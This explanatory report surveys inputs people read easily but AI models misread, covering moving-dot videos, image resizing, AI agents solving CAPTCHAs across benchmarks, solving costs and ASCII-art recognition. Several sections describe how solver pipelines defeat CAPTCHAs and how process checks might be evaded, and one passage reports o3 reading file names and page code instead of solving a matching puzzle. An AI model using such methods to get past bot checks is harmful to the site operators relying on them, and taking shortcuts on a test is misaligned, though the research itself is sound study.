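# Inputs that people read easily and AI misses, and what it means that they are disappearing

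## What is a perceptual gap, and how is it measured?

A perceptual gap is a kind of input that most people read correctly with little effort and that a given AI system misreads. The best-known examples are CAPTCHAs, the tests of warped letters and picture grids that websites used because people could pass them and programs could not. Other examples include large lettering made of typed characters, fonts designed to confuse machines, figures hidden in photographs, and simple tasks such as counting the keys on a ring. The definition has to name a system because a model's successor may not have the same gap a few months later.

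The word "river" can be presented to a person and a language model in three forms. When it is typed into a chat window, the person sees five letters and the model receives one or two numbers. When it is distorted and saved as a picture, the person sees the same five letters, a little harder to make out, and the model receives a grid of small squares that software has turned into lists of numbers. The third form is a video of black and white specks, in which the specks inside the letters drift up and all the others drift down. A person sees the word at once while the video plays but loses it when the video is paused, because any single frame is noise, and the model is usually given single frames.

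For *Time Blindness*, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) made 451 videos that use this and a similar principle to hide words, objects and moving scenes. Six people identified the contents about 98% of the time. In results through April 2026, every model scored 0% without tools, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Three routes into a model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, each represented by its number in a fixed list. The input doesn't include the spelling inside a token, so a model that counts the r's in a word relies on what it learned about that token in training. A reader can also see from the layout that one typed character is directly below another, but the model receives a single long sequence in which the two may be dozens of tokens apart.

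A vision-language model accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Its vision encoder turns images into numbers, but first, software shrinks large images and cuts the result into square patches. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, each patch covers 28 by 28 pixels. The number of patches is found by dividing the image's width and height by 28, rounding each result up, and multiplying the two. Recent Claude models take at most 4,784 patches, and a screenshot from a 4K monitor shrinks from 3,840 pixels wide to 2,576. Lettering 20 pixels high on that screen becomes about 13 pixels high, less than half the height of a patch. On older Claude models, it shrinks to less than 8 pixels.

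Other companies have different limits, and limits also vary between settings within one company. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a picture of 6,000 by 6,000 pixels comes to 35,344 patches at its original size, which is too many for GPT-5.6 to accept, and to 2,500 after resizing. Resizing shrinks each side by a factor of nearly four. The model therefore receives a smaller picture than a person looking at the original file sees, and a tester who forgets this will mistake the effects of resizing for a flaw in the model's vision.

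Still, models fail to read small print for more than one reason. *Hawkeye* (2026), a project on reading tiny text in video, tested models on letters 20 pixels high or less. GPT-5 returned nothing on up to 14.5% of frames. A small open model got stuck repeating itself on 14.3%, and further training cut that to 7.2%. The retrained model also transcribed fine print that the original had skipped in favour of the largest lettering, so the pixels must have contained at least some of the missing text.

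Video loses the most information before it reaches the model. By default, Google extracts one frame per second for its Gemini models. Claude receives only the first frame of an animated GIF, and OpenAI accepts only non-animated GIFs. People also fail at low frame rates. When Upadhyay and colleagues slowed their clips to one frame per second, human accuracy fell to zero, compared with 59.4% at ten frames per second and about 95% at twenty. A moving-dot clip sampled at the default rate therefore mostly tests the sampling rather than the model. To check for this, the researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o, up to thirty frames per second. All four had the frames they needed but did not combine them, and still scored zero.

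The one-frame default is a setting that some models can now change. Several of Google's smaller Gemini models have an "agentic" mode, in which the model chooses which part of a video to load and at what frame rate and resolution. The mode was in Google's documentation by September 1, 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026).

### Seeing and working out

A model can supplement its encoder with tools, which are code or other programs that it runs before it answers. For example, it can crop, enlarge or blur an image, or compare one frame with the next. An agent, a model that acts over many steps, may do this dozens of times for one question.

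People often confuse the claim that a model cannot see something with the much stronger claim that it cannot work it out even with code. The first is about what the network makes of the input directly, while the second is about a larger system that includes tools. For example, ordinary motion-analysis software can recover a word hidden in moving dots, so a model that cannot see the word may still be able to find it by running code. The designer of Ghost Font, a moving-dot typeface from July 2026, acknowledges in the project's documentation that such software can recover the word, according to Critical Playground.

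How much code helps depends on the task. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced 85 picture puzzles that require repeated looking, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting shapes that match a template. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% of them without tools and 50.6% as an agent that could write and run its own code. Three people averaged 96.1%. Most of the agents' gains came on matching and comparing, where a program can measure what the model could not judge by looking. All three agents in the study scored zero on counting tangled loops.

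In one maze, an agent's code misclassified a shadowed hedge as open corridor and traced a path through it. The agent had an image of that path but still accepted the answer. Using code shifted the difficulty from reading the puzzle to checking the program's output, which also requires visual perception. The Fable 5 agent also took 13.9 minutes and cost $7.63 per puzzle, while people needed about half a minute.

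Tools can improve a model's score a great deal or not at all. *ToolVision* (2026) describes a small model that learned when to call specialist vision programs; its average error in counting objects fell from 44.7 to 11.6. But in *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of finding small details in crowded scenes, a cropping tool made little difference to two models built for visual search. One went from 9.0% to 7.7% with the tool and the other from 6.0% to 8.3%. *CueClash* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026 on judging which objects in a picture were closer, taller or touching. The model scored 85.7% without tools and 86.3% with them available, and it used them on half the questions. A score reported without a note on tools can therefore reflect either what a model perceives unaided or what it can do with tools.

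### What a fair test needs

Whether people find a question easy has to be tested, because test writers are poor judges of it. For *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google test of elementary tasks, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave each of 315 candidate questions to four people who had only pen and paper. The writers had thought all of the questions straightforward, but people got 80.3% of the answers right. The team then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved, along with others that proved ambiguous. People scored 90.8% on the remaining 136, partly because the team had removed the questions they most often got wrong. The team also included a question only if at least one of several current models had failed it. Scores on such a test can therefore be used to compare models, but not to estimate how often a model errs on everyday requests.

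A model's score on a perceptual test has to be compared with the score expected from guessing. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes a test of camera movement with six possible answers, so guessing would score 16.7%. People scored 98%, and eight models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was only 7.6 percentage points above chance.

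A low score also needs a matched control: a version of the same task that differs only in the feature suspected of causing the failure, and that the model passes. Without one, a zero might mean that the model misunderstood the question or answered in the wrong format. Upadhyay and colleagues computed the motion in their videos, drew its outlines onto the frames, and ran the test again. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59.1%. It reached 83.3% on hidden objects, which is good evidence that motion was the obstacle there. The evidence is weaker for hidden words, where it scored 56.2%. On moving scenes it scored only 3.5% even with the outlines, so its original zero there is little evidence of a problem with motion in particular.

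Zhang and colleagues ran the opposite control, leaving out the picture. GPT-5.5 solved 2 of the 85 puzzles from the question alone. It did no better with the picture when its reasoning was switched off.

A result should include both the model's name and the test date, because requests under the same name can later go to a different model. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash during the work on *Humanity's First Exam* and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the team left the older model out of its results. Further tests under the old name would have measured the newer model. The reasoning effort setting also matters, since changing it nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the stricter of the two measures described below.

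### One try and many

Single-try accuracy (pass@1) is the share of questions a model answers correctly on one attempt. It is usually the main figure reported, but it doesn't show whether the model misses the same questions every time or different ones on each attempt.

The consistency score, which Kelly and colleagues call family pass^4, is harsher. They grouped their questions into families of four close variants, such as the same counting task with the objects rearranged, and put each question to each model six times. A family's score is the chance that four answers to each of its four questions, sixteen in all, contain no mistake. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to a question. If the model got five of the six right, 5 of those 15 choices contain no mistake, so the question's score is one third. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, and the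 model's result is the average over all families.

| Correct answers out of six, for the four variants | Single-try accuracy | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 6, 6, 6, 5 | 95.8% | 33.3% |
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 91.7% | 11.1% |
| 6, 6, 6, 3 | 87.5% | 0% |

One wrong answer in 24 removes two thirds of the family's score, so small differences between models on single tries become larger on consistency. In November 2026, without tools and at their highest effort settings, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on consistency, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%.

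Those last two figures aren't comparable to the human 90.8%, because the people in the study answered one question from each family, once. If a person erred at random on 9% of questions, they would get sixteen in a row right about one time in five. Human errors are probably not random in that way, but no one has measured human consistency on these tasks, so the strict figure may understate how well the machines do relative to people.

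Together, the two measures separate two conditions that a single number combines. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes decisive failure at a task from performance that looks adequate but is unstable. Roughly half of the shortfall in consistency that Kelly and colleagues found came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half came from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Only the first half fits the definition of a perceptual gap comfortably, because in the second half the model can evidently read the input at least some of the time.

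### Failures that resemble a gap

A model can read an input correctly and still fail the test, most often when the test involves clicking. Claude reports positions in the coordinates of the shrunken image it receives, so for a button 3,000 pixels from the left edge of a 4K screenshot it would give a position of about 2,012. If a program passes that number to the mouse without converting it, the click will land nearly a thousand pixels too far left, and the log will record a miss even though the model found the button.

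A refusal can also be mistaken for a failure to see. Anthropic does not let Claude name people in photographs, whether or not it could recognize them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time on *Humanity's First Exam*, even though the questions are harmless. Its consistency score would have been 67.4% if Kelly and colleagues had counted those refusals as correct. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its output length limit before answering on 2% of tries. An agent can also fail because of a time limit. If it needs fourteen minutes for a picture, it fails any puzzle that expires in two, even if its answer would have been right.

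A model can also read an input correctly and then slip when giving its answer. Among 132 failures on simple text procedures, Kelly and colleagues counted 42 in which the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one. Such errors are easy to mistake for an effect of tokens, but they did not account for most failures. Across all 18 models, 95% of failures were plain wrong answers, and another AI model classified nearly three quarters of those as errors of visual perception.

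### The reverse gap

A reverse gap is an input that a machine can read but a person cannot read or does not notice. NVIDIA has described a method in which software hides a message in printed text by changing the letter shapes too slightly for a reader to notice. A neural network then recovers the message from a smartphone photograph of the page.

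## Which CAPTCHAs can AI solve?

By mid-2026, the leading vision-language models could read text CAPTCHAs almost perfectly and solve most of the picture puzzles that websites had replaced them with. They still failed puzzles that researchers had designed to exploit the models' weaknesses, and tests that checked pointer movement as well as the final answer.

CAPTCHAs were in use before they had that name. According to *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026), the search engine AltaVista began asking visitors in 1997 to read distorted text before they could submit a web address. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) gave the practice a theory. Its first example was a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, in which students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted thousands of times. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while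 no other school reached 1,000.

"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass and current programs cannot. Formally, at least a share α of people must pass with a probability above β, and it must be possible to use any program that passes with a probability above η to solve an AI problem that specialists agree is hard. For distorted words, the hard problem was reading them, which machine vision could not yet do reliably.

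Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win situation, because either the test keeps programs out or someone breaks it and solves a useful problem in AI. They also wrote that many AI researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually, so they knew that any given test would one day stop working. This is less of a drawback for a CAPTCHA than for encryption, because a CAPTCHA only has to hold while the visitor is answering it, while encryption often has to protect a message for years.

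A CAPTCHA must, by definition, work even if an attacker knows everything about it except the random choices behind each puzzle. A test that drew its questions from a secret book would not qualify, because anyone who obtained the book could pass without any advance in AI.

### From warped letters to small games

Distorted text worked as a CAPTCHA because optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of text into text, often misread warped and overlapping letters. Mori and Malik published an attack on one such test in 2003, the same year CAPTCHAs were formally defined. Neural networks trained on many examples then made programs more accurate. By 2014, programs could read text CAPTCHAs with over 99% accuracy, while people managed 33%, according to figures cited in *CAPTURE* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025). More distortion would then have hurt people more than programs.

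In December 2014 Google replaced the default challenge in its widely used reCAPTCHA service with a tickbox and an automatic estimate of the risk that the visitor was a bot. The puzzles that remained were mostly grids of photographs, in which the visitor picks every square that shows, say, a bus. Object detectors, networks trained to find and label things in photographs, broke these. In 2024 Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer used one to solve nearly all of reCAPTCHA's grids. Detectors could also find the gap in sliding puzzles, where the visitor drags a piece into place, and one research group passed five commercial versions more than 87.5% of the time.

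Companies such as Arkose Labs then moved to small logic puzzles, like matching icons or checking whether several dice add up to a given number. A detector can find the dice but cannot read the instruction. Vision-language models can do both, and *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) credits them with ending this generation of CAPTCHAs as well.

The newest designs are interactive and require the visitor to drag pieces, click in time, or remember something the page no longer shows. Some services have dropped the puzzle, as Google did in 2018 with a version of reCAPTCHA that only scores a visitor's behaviour.

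### What a pass costs

A CAPTCHA works if attackers spend more on automation than they earn from it. If each try costs *c* and a share *p* of tries succeeds, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. For example, if each try costs 2 cents and a spammer's bot passes 5% of the time, the bot needs 20 tries on average to open an account, which costs the spammer 40 cents. If the spammer can earn a dollar from that account, the CAPTCHA has failed, even though it blocked 95% of the tries.

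A site can respond by asking for two passes in a row, which von Ahn and colleagues proposed as a way to widen a small gap between human and bot pass rates. The attacker pays for a second puzzle only when the bot passes the first, so an attempt costs 2.1 cents on average. If the two results are independent, one attempt in 400 succeeds, and an account now costs $8.40. But a visitor who passes 90% of single puzzles gets through only 81% of the time and spends twice as long. Limiting the number of tries from one address is easier on visitors, and it raises the cost of each try because the attacker needs more addresses.

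Even a puzzle that no machine can solve adds only a few cents to the price of a fake account if the attacker can pass it on to a hired person. According to Rijo, the solving service 2Captcha, which uses human workers when automatic recognition fails, advertises ordinary image puzzles at $0.50 to $1.00 per thousand and reCAPTCHA's picture version at $1.00 to $2.99. At the highest of those prices, a solution costs 0.3 cents, less than a hundredth of the cost for the bot in the example. Puzzles that take longer would cost more, but a worker paid $2 an hour who needs half a minute for each would still cost less than 2 cents a puzzle.

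In a 2023 study with 1,400 participants, Searles, Tsudik and colleagues found that people solved distorted-text CAPTCHAs 50% to 84% of the time, while programs solved them nearly 100% of the time. According to 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), the programs' scores came from earlier research on CAPTCHA attacks. The two groups therefore did not face the same puzzles.

People scored higher in other studies. The testers Zhang and Zhou recruited scored 99.8% on printed words and 87.4% on mixed letters and digits, where a zero is easily confused with the letter O. Scores depend on the puzzle and on who is answering. A site that makes its CAPTCHA harder in order to stop bots also turns away some customers.

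### Twenty puzzle types in May 2025

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the first open test of how agents handle the newer puzzles in a working browser. It includes 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as sliders, jigsaws, dice counting and clicking icons in order. Commercial puzzles are not open to researchers, so designers or an image generator made the pictures. The test leaves out distorted text and plain image classification because simple programs already solved both.

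Each model controlled a browser through Browser Use, a program that shows the model screenshots and carries out its clicks. People scored 93.3%. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 40.0%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 25.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.0%.

These scores are coarse because each agent attempted each CAPTCHA type only once. A single puzzle was worth five percentage points, which is the entire difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More expensive runs did not reliably score higher. A full run cost $66.40 with o3 and $94.60 with the older o1, which scored 5.0%, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 20.0% for $7.30. Each solved puzzle cost about $8 with o3 and about $1.80 with DeepSeek-V3, more than most fake accounts could plausibly earn back.

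Luo and colleagues also asked people and models how many steps a puzzle takes. In one puzzle, the visitor clicks four icons in a given order. A person counted three steps: find the order, click the icons, submit. The o3 model counted five, because it listed memorising the order and checking the page after every click as separate steps. The researchers call this overthinking, but a long list of small steps can also help a program that carries out each one reliably.

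### Solving a puzzle in steps

Newer models soon solved the older puzzles. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Open CaptchaWorld*, reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 passed animal-selection puzzles 100% of the time. All nine models in the 2025 study had also solved these. Models improved more on Bingo, where the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a line. Only two of the nine had solved it in 2025, but the 2026 models passed it 80% to 90% of the time.

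An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 shows why. It took a screenshot, wrote out the grid row by row, looked for a swap that would complete a line, clicked the two cells and submitted its answer. Once it had turned the picture into a list, it needed only a short search, and it could check each step before taking the next.

Specialised solvers make the same split by design. In *VIPER Strike*, Qi, He and colleagues (2026) attacked puzzles from six Chinese providers in which the visitor must click, for example, the object directly below the letter T. Their system first runs an object detector that lists everything in the picture with its shape, colour, orientation and position. Another component picks out the objects and relations mentioned in the instruction and discards the rest of the list. If the instruction contains "below", the system uses simple geometry to find the object underneath. Finally,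 a language model chooses where to click.

The team also ran the system with parts missing. Given only the picture and the question, GPT-4o answered between 7% and 31% correctly, depending on the provider. Adding the detector's list of what was in the picture produced the largest gain, raising the score to between 62% and 77%, so most of GPT-4o's original errors were failures to recognise what was in the picture. The detector had learned from only 800 labelled images. The full system scored 86% to 98%, while ten people scored 88% to 95% on the same puzzles. With GPT-4o, the full system took four to six seconds per puzzle, slightly less than the people needed.

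Qi and colleagues ran these tests offline on saved puzzles, so live services that limit request rates and check behaviour might stop their solver more often. They also tried to defend against the solver by rewording the instructions with synonyms, negations and extra references. This cut its score from 93.6% to 85.2%, which would barely change the cost of an attack. They did not check whether people could still follow the reworded instructions.

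Zhang and Zhou's *CAPTURE* collection covers a wider range, with 61,464 puzzles of 25 types from 31 vendors. In December 2025 they reported results for eleven models, most of them from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When simply asked to solve the puzzle, the models averaged 84% on printed words, 49% on one kind of photo grid and 1% on jigsaws. They averaged 24% on the version of reCAPTCHA that cuts one photograph into 16 squares, and almost all of them described nine squares instead.

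Zhang and Zhou then separated the instruction from the picture, had the model read both again and asked it to describe what it saw. The average score rose from 11% to 80% on sliders and from 50% to 82% on dice sums. On letters hidden in an optical illusion, it stayed at about 1%, compared with 99.9% for people. The changes helped when a model had confused the instruction with the puzzle, but not when it could not see the figure.

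The slider result is limited because the models only described where the piece should go and did not move it. The researchers compared these descriptions with the right answer. Most of the scores are whole multiples of 1/19, 1/21 or 1/38, so each model probably attempted only a few dozen puzzles of each type, even though the collection is large.

### Twenty-seven puzzles designed against agents

After showing that the older puzzles no longer worked, Liu and colleagues designed 27 new families of puzzles. In one, the visitor imagines rolling a die along a path and reports which face ends up on top. Others ask how many holes a shape has, which pictures have plausible shadows, or what word appears in moving specks. A program generates the puzzles and answers for 25 of the families, so a website would never run out. *Spatial CAPTCHA*, which Kharlamova and colleagues proposed in 2025, also generates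 spatial reasoning puzzles automatically.

In February 2026, no model passed more than 5.9% of these puzzles. Each model worked in a browser through Browser Use, as in the 2025 study. The last column shows each run's cost in dollars divided by its number of passes.

| Model | Puzzles tried | Passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | 5.9% | $3,122 | about $390 |
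| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 3.2% | $6.50 | about $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 3.0% | $224 | about $56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 1.3% | $50 | about $7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that attacks on the new puzzles would be "financially ruinous" whatever the budget. By their own figures, that is true of GPT-5.2 but not of Gemini 3 Flash. At about 1.3 cents a try and a 3.2% pass rate, a pass with Gemini 3 Flash costs 39 cents, almost exactly the price in the worked example above. That is too much for many purposes, but not ruinous. The puzzles might still keep AI agents out because hiring people would be cheaper, but the site would then have unwanted human visitors instead.

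The low scores also partly reflect how the team chose the puzzles. They kept a puzzle family only if Gemini 3 Flash passed fewer than 30% of a trial set and people passed more than 90%. This is a sensible way to build a defence, but it means that the results describe the weak points of early 2026 models rather than their general ability with puzzles, and that the team would have to repeat the selection for each new model.

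A second experiment comes closer to the 2003 definition, under which the attacker knows how the test works. Gemini 3 Pro read the code that generates and checks each family of puzzles and wrote a hint for solving it. With the hints, Gemini 3 Flash doubled its overall score to 6.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from one family, in which the visitor must click red dots as they appear. The model's score on that family rose from 15% to 100%. If a website served all 27 families equally often, a bot that could solve only that one would pass 3.7% of the time. The website could remove the family, but an attacker needs to find only one such weakness.

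Motion accounts for much of the rest. Ten of the families use animated images, but the agent received only one still screenshot at each step. Words formed by moving specks are invisible in a still, as in the videos of Upadhyay and colleagues, so a zero on such a puzzle is little evidence of whether a model could read it from a video. These puzzles keep an agent out only until someone gives it a screen recorder and ordinary motion-analysis software. Some of the animations also add as much as nine megabytes to a page, which makes it slow to load on a poor phone connection.

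People did well, but those with a computing background did better. They passed 98.8% of the puzzles and took 31 seconds on average, or two minutes for the hardest family. Eight people without that background, including two who had only finished primary school and one in their eighties, passed 85.2%. At that rate, a website that adopted the new puzzles would turn away roughly one ordinary visitor in seven on the first try. The oldest of the eight passed 66.7%. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, reported in 2022 that its puzzle-free check had cut the average time visitors spent from 32 seconds to about one.

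### When the process counts too

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models in June 2026 on ten families of CAPTCHA closer to those on real websites. The models acted as agents that saw the page, clicked and dragged, and had up to 20 minutes for each puzzle. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read every text CAPTCHA correctly, and Grok 4 read 97.75%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average over the ten families, at 90.0%.

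The researchers then made the test more realistic in separate ways. They surrounded the puzzle with an ordinary web page and decoy buttons, made five of the families harder, and checked the recorded pointer movements as well as the answer for eight families.

| Model | Clean page (10 families) | Cluttered page (10) | Harder puzzles (5) | Answer only (8) | Answer and process (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
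| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

Clutter lowered scores less than one might expect, and sometimes not at all. GPT-5.4's score on sliders rose from 68.5% to 100% when the page was more cluttered. Clutter is very unlikely to have helped, so differences of several points between these columns may be partly noise.

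The process checks had the largest effect. For a slider, the recorded drag had to be continuous. For puzzles with several targets, the clicks could not all land at the same distance and angle from the centre of each target, because human clicks scatter. In puzzles with tiles or pieces, every move had to be legal. Opus 4.6 fell from 98% to 10% on sliders and from 97% to 9% on clicking photographed objects in order.

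The model had nearly always found the answer, so those failures have little to do with seeing or understanding the puzzle. They probably depend as much on the software that turns the model's decisions into pointer movements as on the model. This part of the gap looks easier to close than a failure to see the puzzle correctly, because programs that imitate the path of a human hand already exist. Song and colleagues gave no human scores, so it is unclear how many people would fail the same checks, for example because they use a touchscreen or a keyboard.

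### Failures of sight and failures of action

Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores on their new puzzles mainly to errors of interaction, in which agents look at the right part of the page and then do the wrong thing. In one jigsaw, the agent scrolled, considered the pieces and clicked Submit at the sixth step without dragging any of them. That is clearly a failure of action, but only three of the 27 puzzle families require dragging.

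In six families the visitor only has to type a number or a word, which any agent can do. No model passed more than 20% of the puzzles in any of the six, and every model scored zero on counting holes. Three of the six use motion, so the screenshots may explain the low scores on those. The other three (counting holes, counting partly covered shapes and rolling the die) use still pictures, so the obstacle is more likely to be sight or spatial reasoning. The hole-counting result also fits the test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, in which every agent failed to count tangled loops even with code.

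Two CAPTCHA families in *HLL* work as a controlled comparison, although its designers did not present them as one. Both require clicking several targets in a given order, but one uses objects in photographs and the other uses small symbols. Opus 4.6 passed 96.5% of the photograph tasks and 55.5% of the symbol tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85.75% and 28.25%, and Grok 4 passed 78.5% and 32.5%. Since these models could click photographed objects in order, the main difficulty with symbols was probably telling them apart or locating them. Song and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of keeping track of a sequence.

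AI can also fail a CAPTCHA because it requires precise movement. When the researchers shrank the slider's handle and allowed less error, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 92.25% to zero, and Opus 4.6's fell from 98.25% to 65.25%. Both could presumably still see the gap, but they more often failed to place the piece accurately enough. Slightly misjudging the position can cause the same error, so it is hard to completely separate problems of sight from problems of action.

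Some failures come from a bad choice of method. Luo and colleagues observed that in one object-matching puzzle, o3 relied on image file names and text in the page's code instead of comparing the pictures. The red-dot puzzles are another example, since a written hint raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 15% to 100%. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a solver that overruled a correct answer from a simple script and lost 20 points, while weaker models accepted the script's answer and did better.

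AI can also fail a CAPTCHA by taking too long. *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a transcript that Anthropic released in September 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 met a CAPTCHA while trying to upload a file. The model deliberated over the odd-one-out puzzle for so long that the puzzle expired.

### Models released since the summer

The models in *HLL* date from before the summer of 2026, and newer ones are considerably better at using a computer. *Astra 非机器人验证 48 关全通，再见 reCAPTCHA！* (郑, 2026) reports that on September 7 an OpenAI employee showed GPT-6 Astra completing all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a parody of CAPTCHAs made by the independent game developer Neal Agarwal. The levels include finding a hidden character in a crowd, drawing a near-perfect circle and parking a car.

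The game covers many of the skills that agents lacked in the earlier benchmarks, such as drawing precisely and keeping track of a changing page. But someone chose to publish this run, so we can't infer a pass rate from it, and no website uses the game to keep bots out. The run also gives no evidence about process checks like those in *HLL*. Even so, it suggests that a defence that depends on agents being clumsy won't last long.

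Cost may remain a barrier a little longer than difficulty. In the July 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 with code cost about $15 for each picture puzzle it solved. Cheaper systems are already available for the common types. In a study that Schneier (2026) highlighted in October in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, one such system scored 85.4% across 16 classes of CAPTCHA and improved with use. It combines a fast detector with a slower, openly available vision-language model, which it uses only when the detector's confidence is low, so most familiar puzzles cost almost nothing to solve.

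## Can models read shapes made of characters, dots or fragments?

ASCII art is a picture or large lettering made of typed characters. People recognise it by looking at the whole arrangement and ignoring the individual characters. In tests published through November 2026, models often failed to do this, whether they received the characters as text or as an image. They also had trouble with figures made of coloured dots and with words that were cut up or printed on top of each other. On some of these tasks, newer models did much worse than older ones.

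### One letter in five rows

This is a capital H made of typed characters:

```
#   #
#   #
#####
#   #
#   #
```

A person sees an H made of # characters as two vertical strokes joined by a bar, but a language model receives its five rows end to end, with a line break between rows. Suppose the software that splits text into tokens makes one token of each single #, each run of three spaces, each line break and the whole middle bar. Real systems differ in the details, but this division turns the H into 17 tokens. The left stroke is in tokens 1, 5, 9, 11 and 15, and the right stroke is in tokens 3, 7, 9, 13 and 17.

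The pieces of a stroke are no longer adjacent, and the distance between them changes from row to row. Token 9 belongs to both strokes and to the bar. To find the H, the model has to work out each character's column from the lengths of the tokens before it in the row. The input does not include those lengths, so the model must have learned them in training.

The same character can also merge with different neighbours in different rows, so a straight vertical line may consist of several different tokens. Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, and Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *ASCIIEval*, suspect that this division into tokens causes much of the problem. Neither tested this directly, for example by comparing models that differ only in how they divide text.

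Models can partly overcome the difficulty. Jia and colleagues collected 3,526 drawings made of text characters by human artists, averaging 17 lines each, and asked models to choose what each one showed from four options. The wrong options came from the same group as the right one, so a model could not pass by telling animals from vehicles. Three people scored between 97% and 100% on samples of 100 drawings. A later version of the study covers models up to GPT-5. Among models given only text, GPT-5 scored highest, 20 percentage points above the open model DeepSeek-V3 but still far below people.

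Extra training helped a small open model, Qwen3-8B, only when the examples explained what each part of a drawing represented. The model originally scored 28.3% on text, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. Training it on thousands of drawings with only their correct answers did not help. Adding the explanations raised its score to 35.7%, the fifth highest among the models tested on text. Jia and colleagues doubt that the model learned to see the drawings, and think it memorised fragments and learned to combine them.

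The difficulty probably extends beyond drawings, because models that did well on this test also tended to do well on questions about tables, where meaning also depends on columns. *Dwarf Fortress and Claude's ASCII Art Blindness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same difficulty when Claude tried to play a game whose map consists of typed characters. Claude had trouble interpreting the screen, even after its user switched to a simpler game.

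### When the characters have a meaning of their own

Showing ASCII art as an image restores the column alignment, but a model may then read the small characters instead of the shape they form. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Text Speaks Louder than Vision*, tested this with 100 insults and other negative words. They drew each word in large letters made of smaller characters, in seven versions that differed only in their small characters. The models had to label each picture's emotional tone as negative, neutral or positive. Only the large word was negative, so a model that answered "negative" had probably read it.

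| What the large word was made of | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid blocks | 100% | 84% | 40% |
| Symbols such as # and @ | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Capital letters | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Smiling emoji | 88% | 88% | 32% |
| Lines from a cheerful poem | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o labelled 84% of the poem pictures positive, and one of its explanations mentioned hope, music and resilience. But the large words were still visible. By a standard measure of image similarity, the versions made of symbols, digits, letters and poems were about equally close to the original lettering.

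Smiling-face emoji are as cheerful as the poem, but GPT-4o still gave the right answer for 88% of the words made from them, so a positive meaning does not hide the shape by itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models treated emoji as parts of a picture rather than as text to read.

Telling GPT-4o not to read any text did not change its scores on digits, letters, words or poems. Giving it three worked examples raised its score on letters from 4% to 40%, but it still scored zero on words and poems.

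Shrinking the picture worked much better. On a subset of 20 words, GPT-4o's score on the poem version rose from 0% at 1,200 by 600 pixels to 90% at 400 by 200. People also struggle to read the small letters at that size, so shrinking hides the text and leaves the shape, much as squinting does. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could recognise the large words and that the small letters interfered. Wang and colleagues did not report how well people did on the task, and all the models in the table date from 2024.

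Jia and colleagues found that some newer open vision-language models were better than their predecessors at OCR but worse at recognising ASCII art in images. Training a model to read every small character may therefore make it more likely to miss the shape the characters form.

*ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do best when given both the text and the image, using 5,135 drawings of 752 kinds of things, again with four options per question. Having both might help because the text identifies every character exactly and the image preserves the layout.

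| Model | Text only | Image only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 77.5% | 76.6% |
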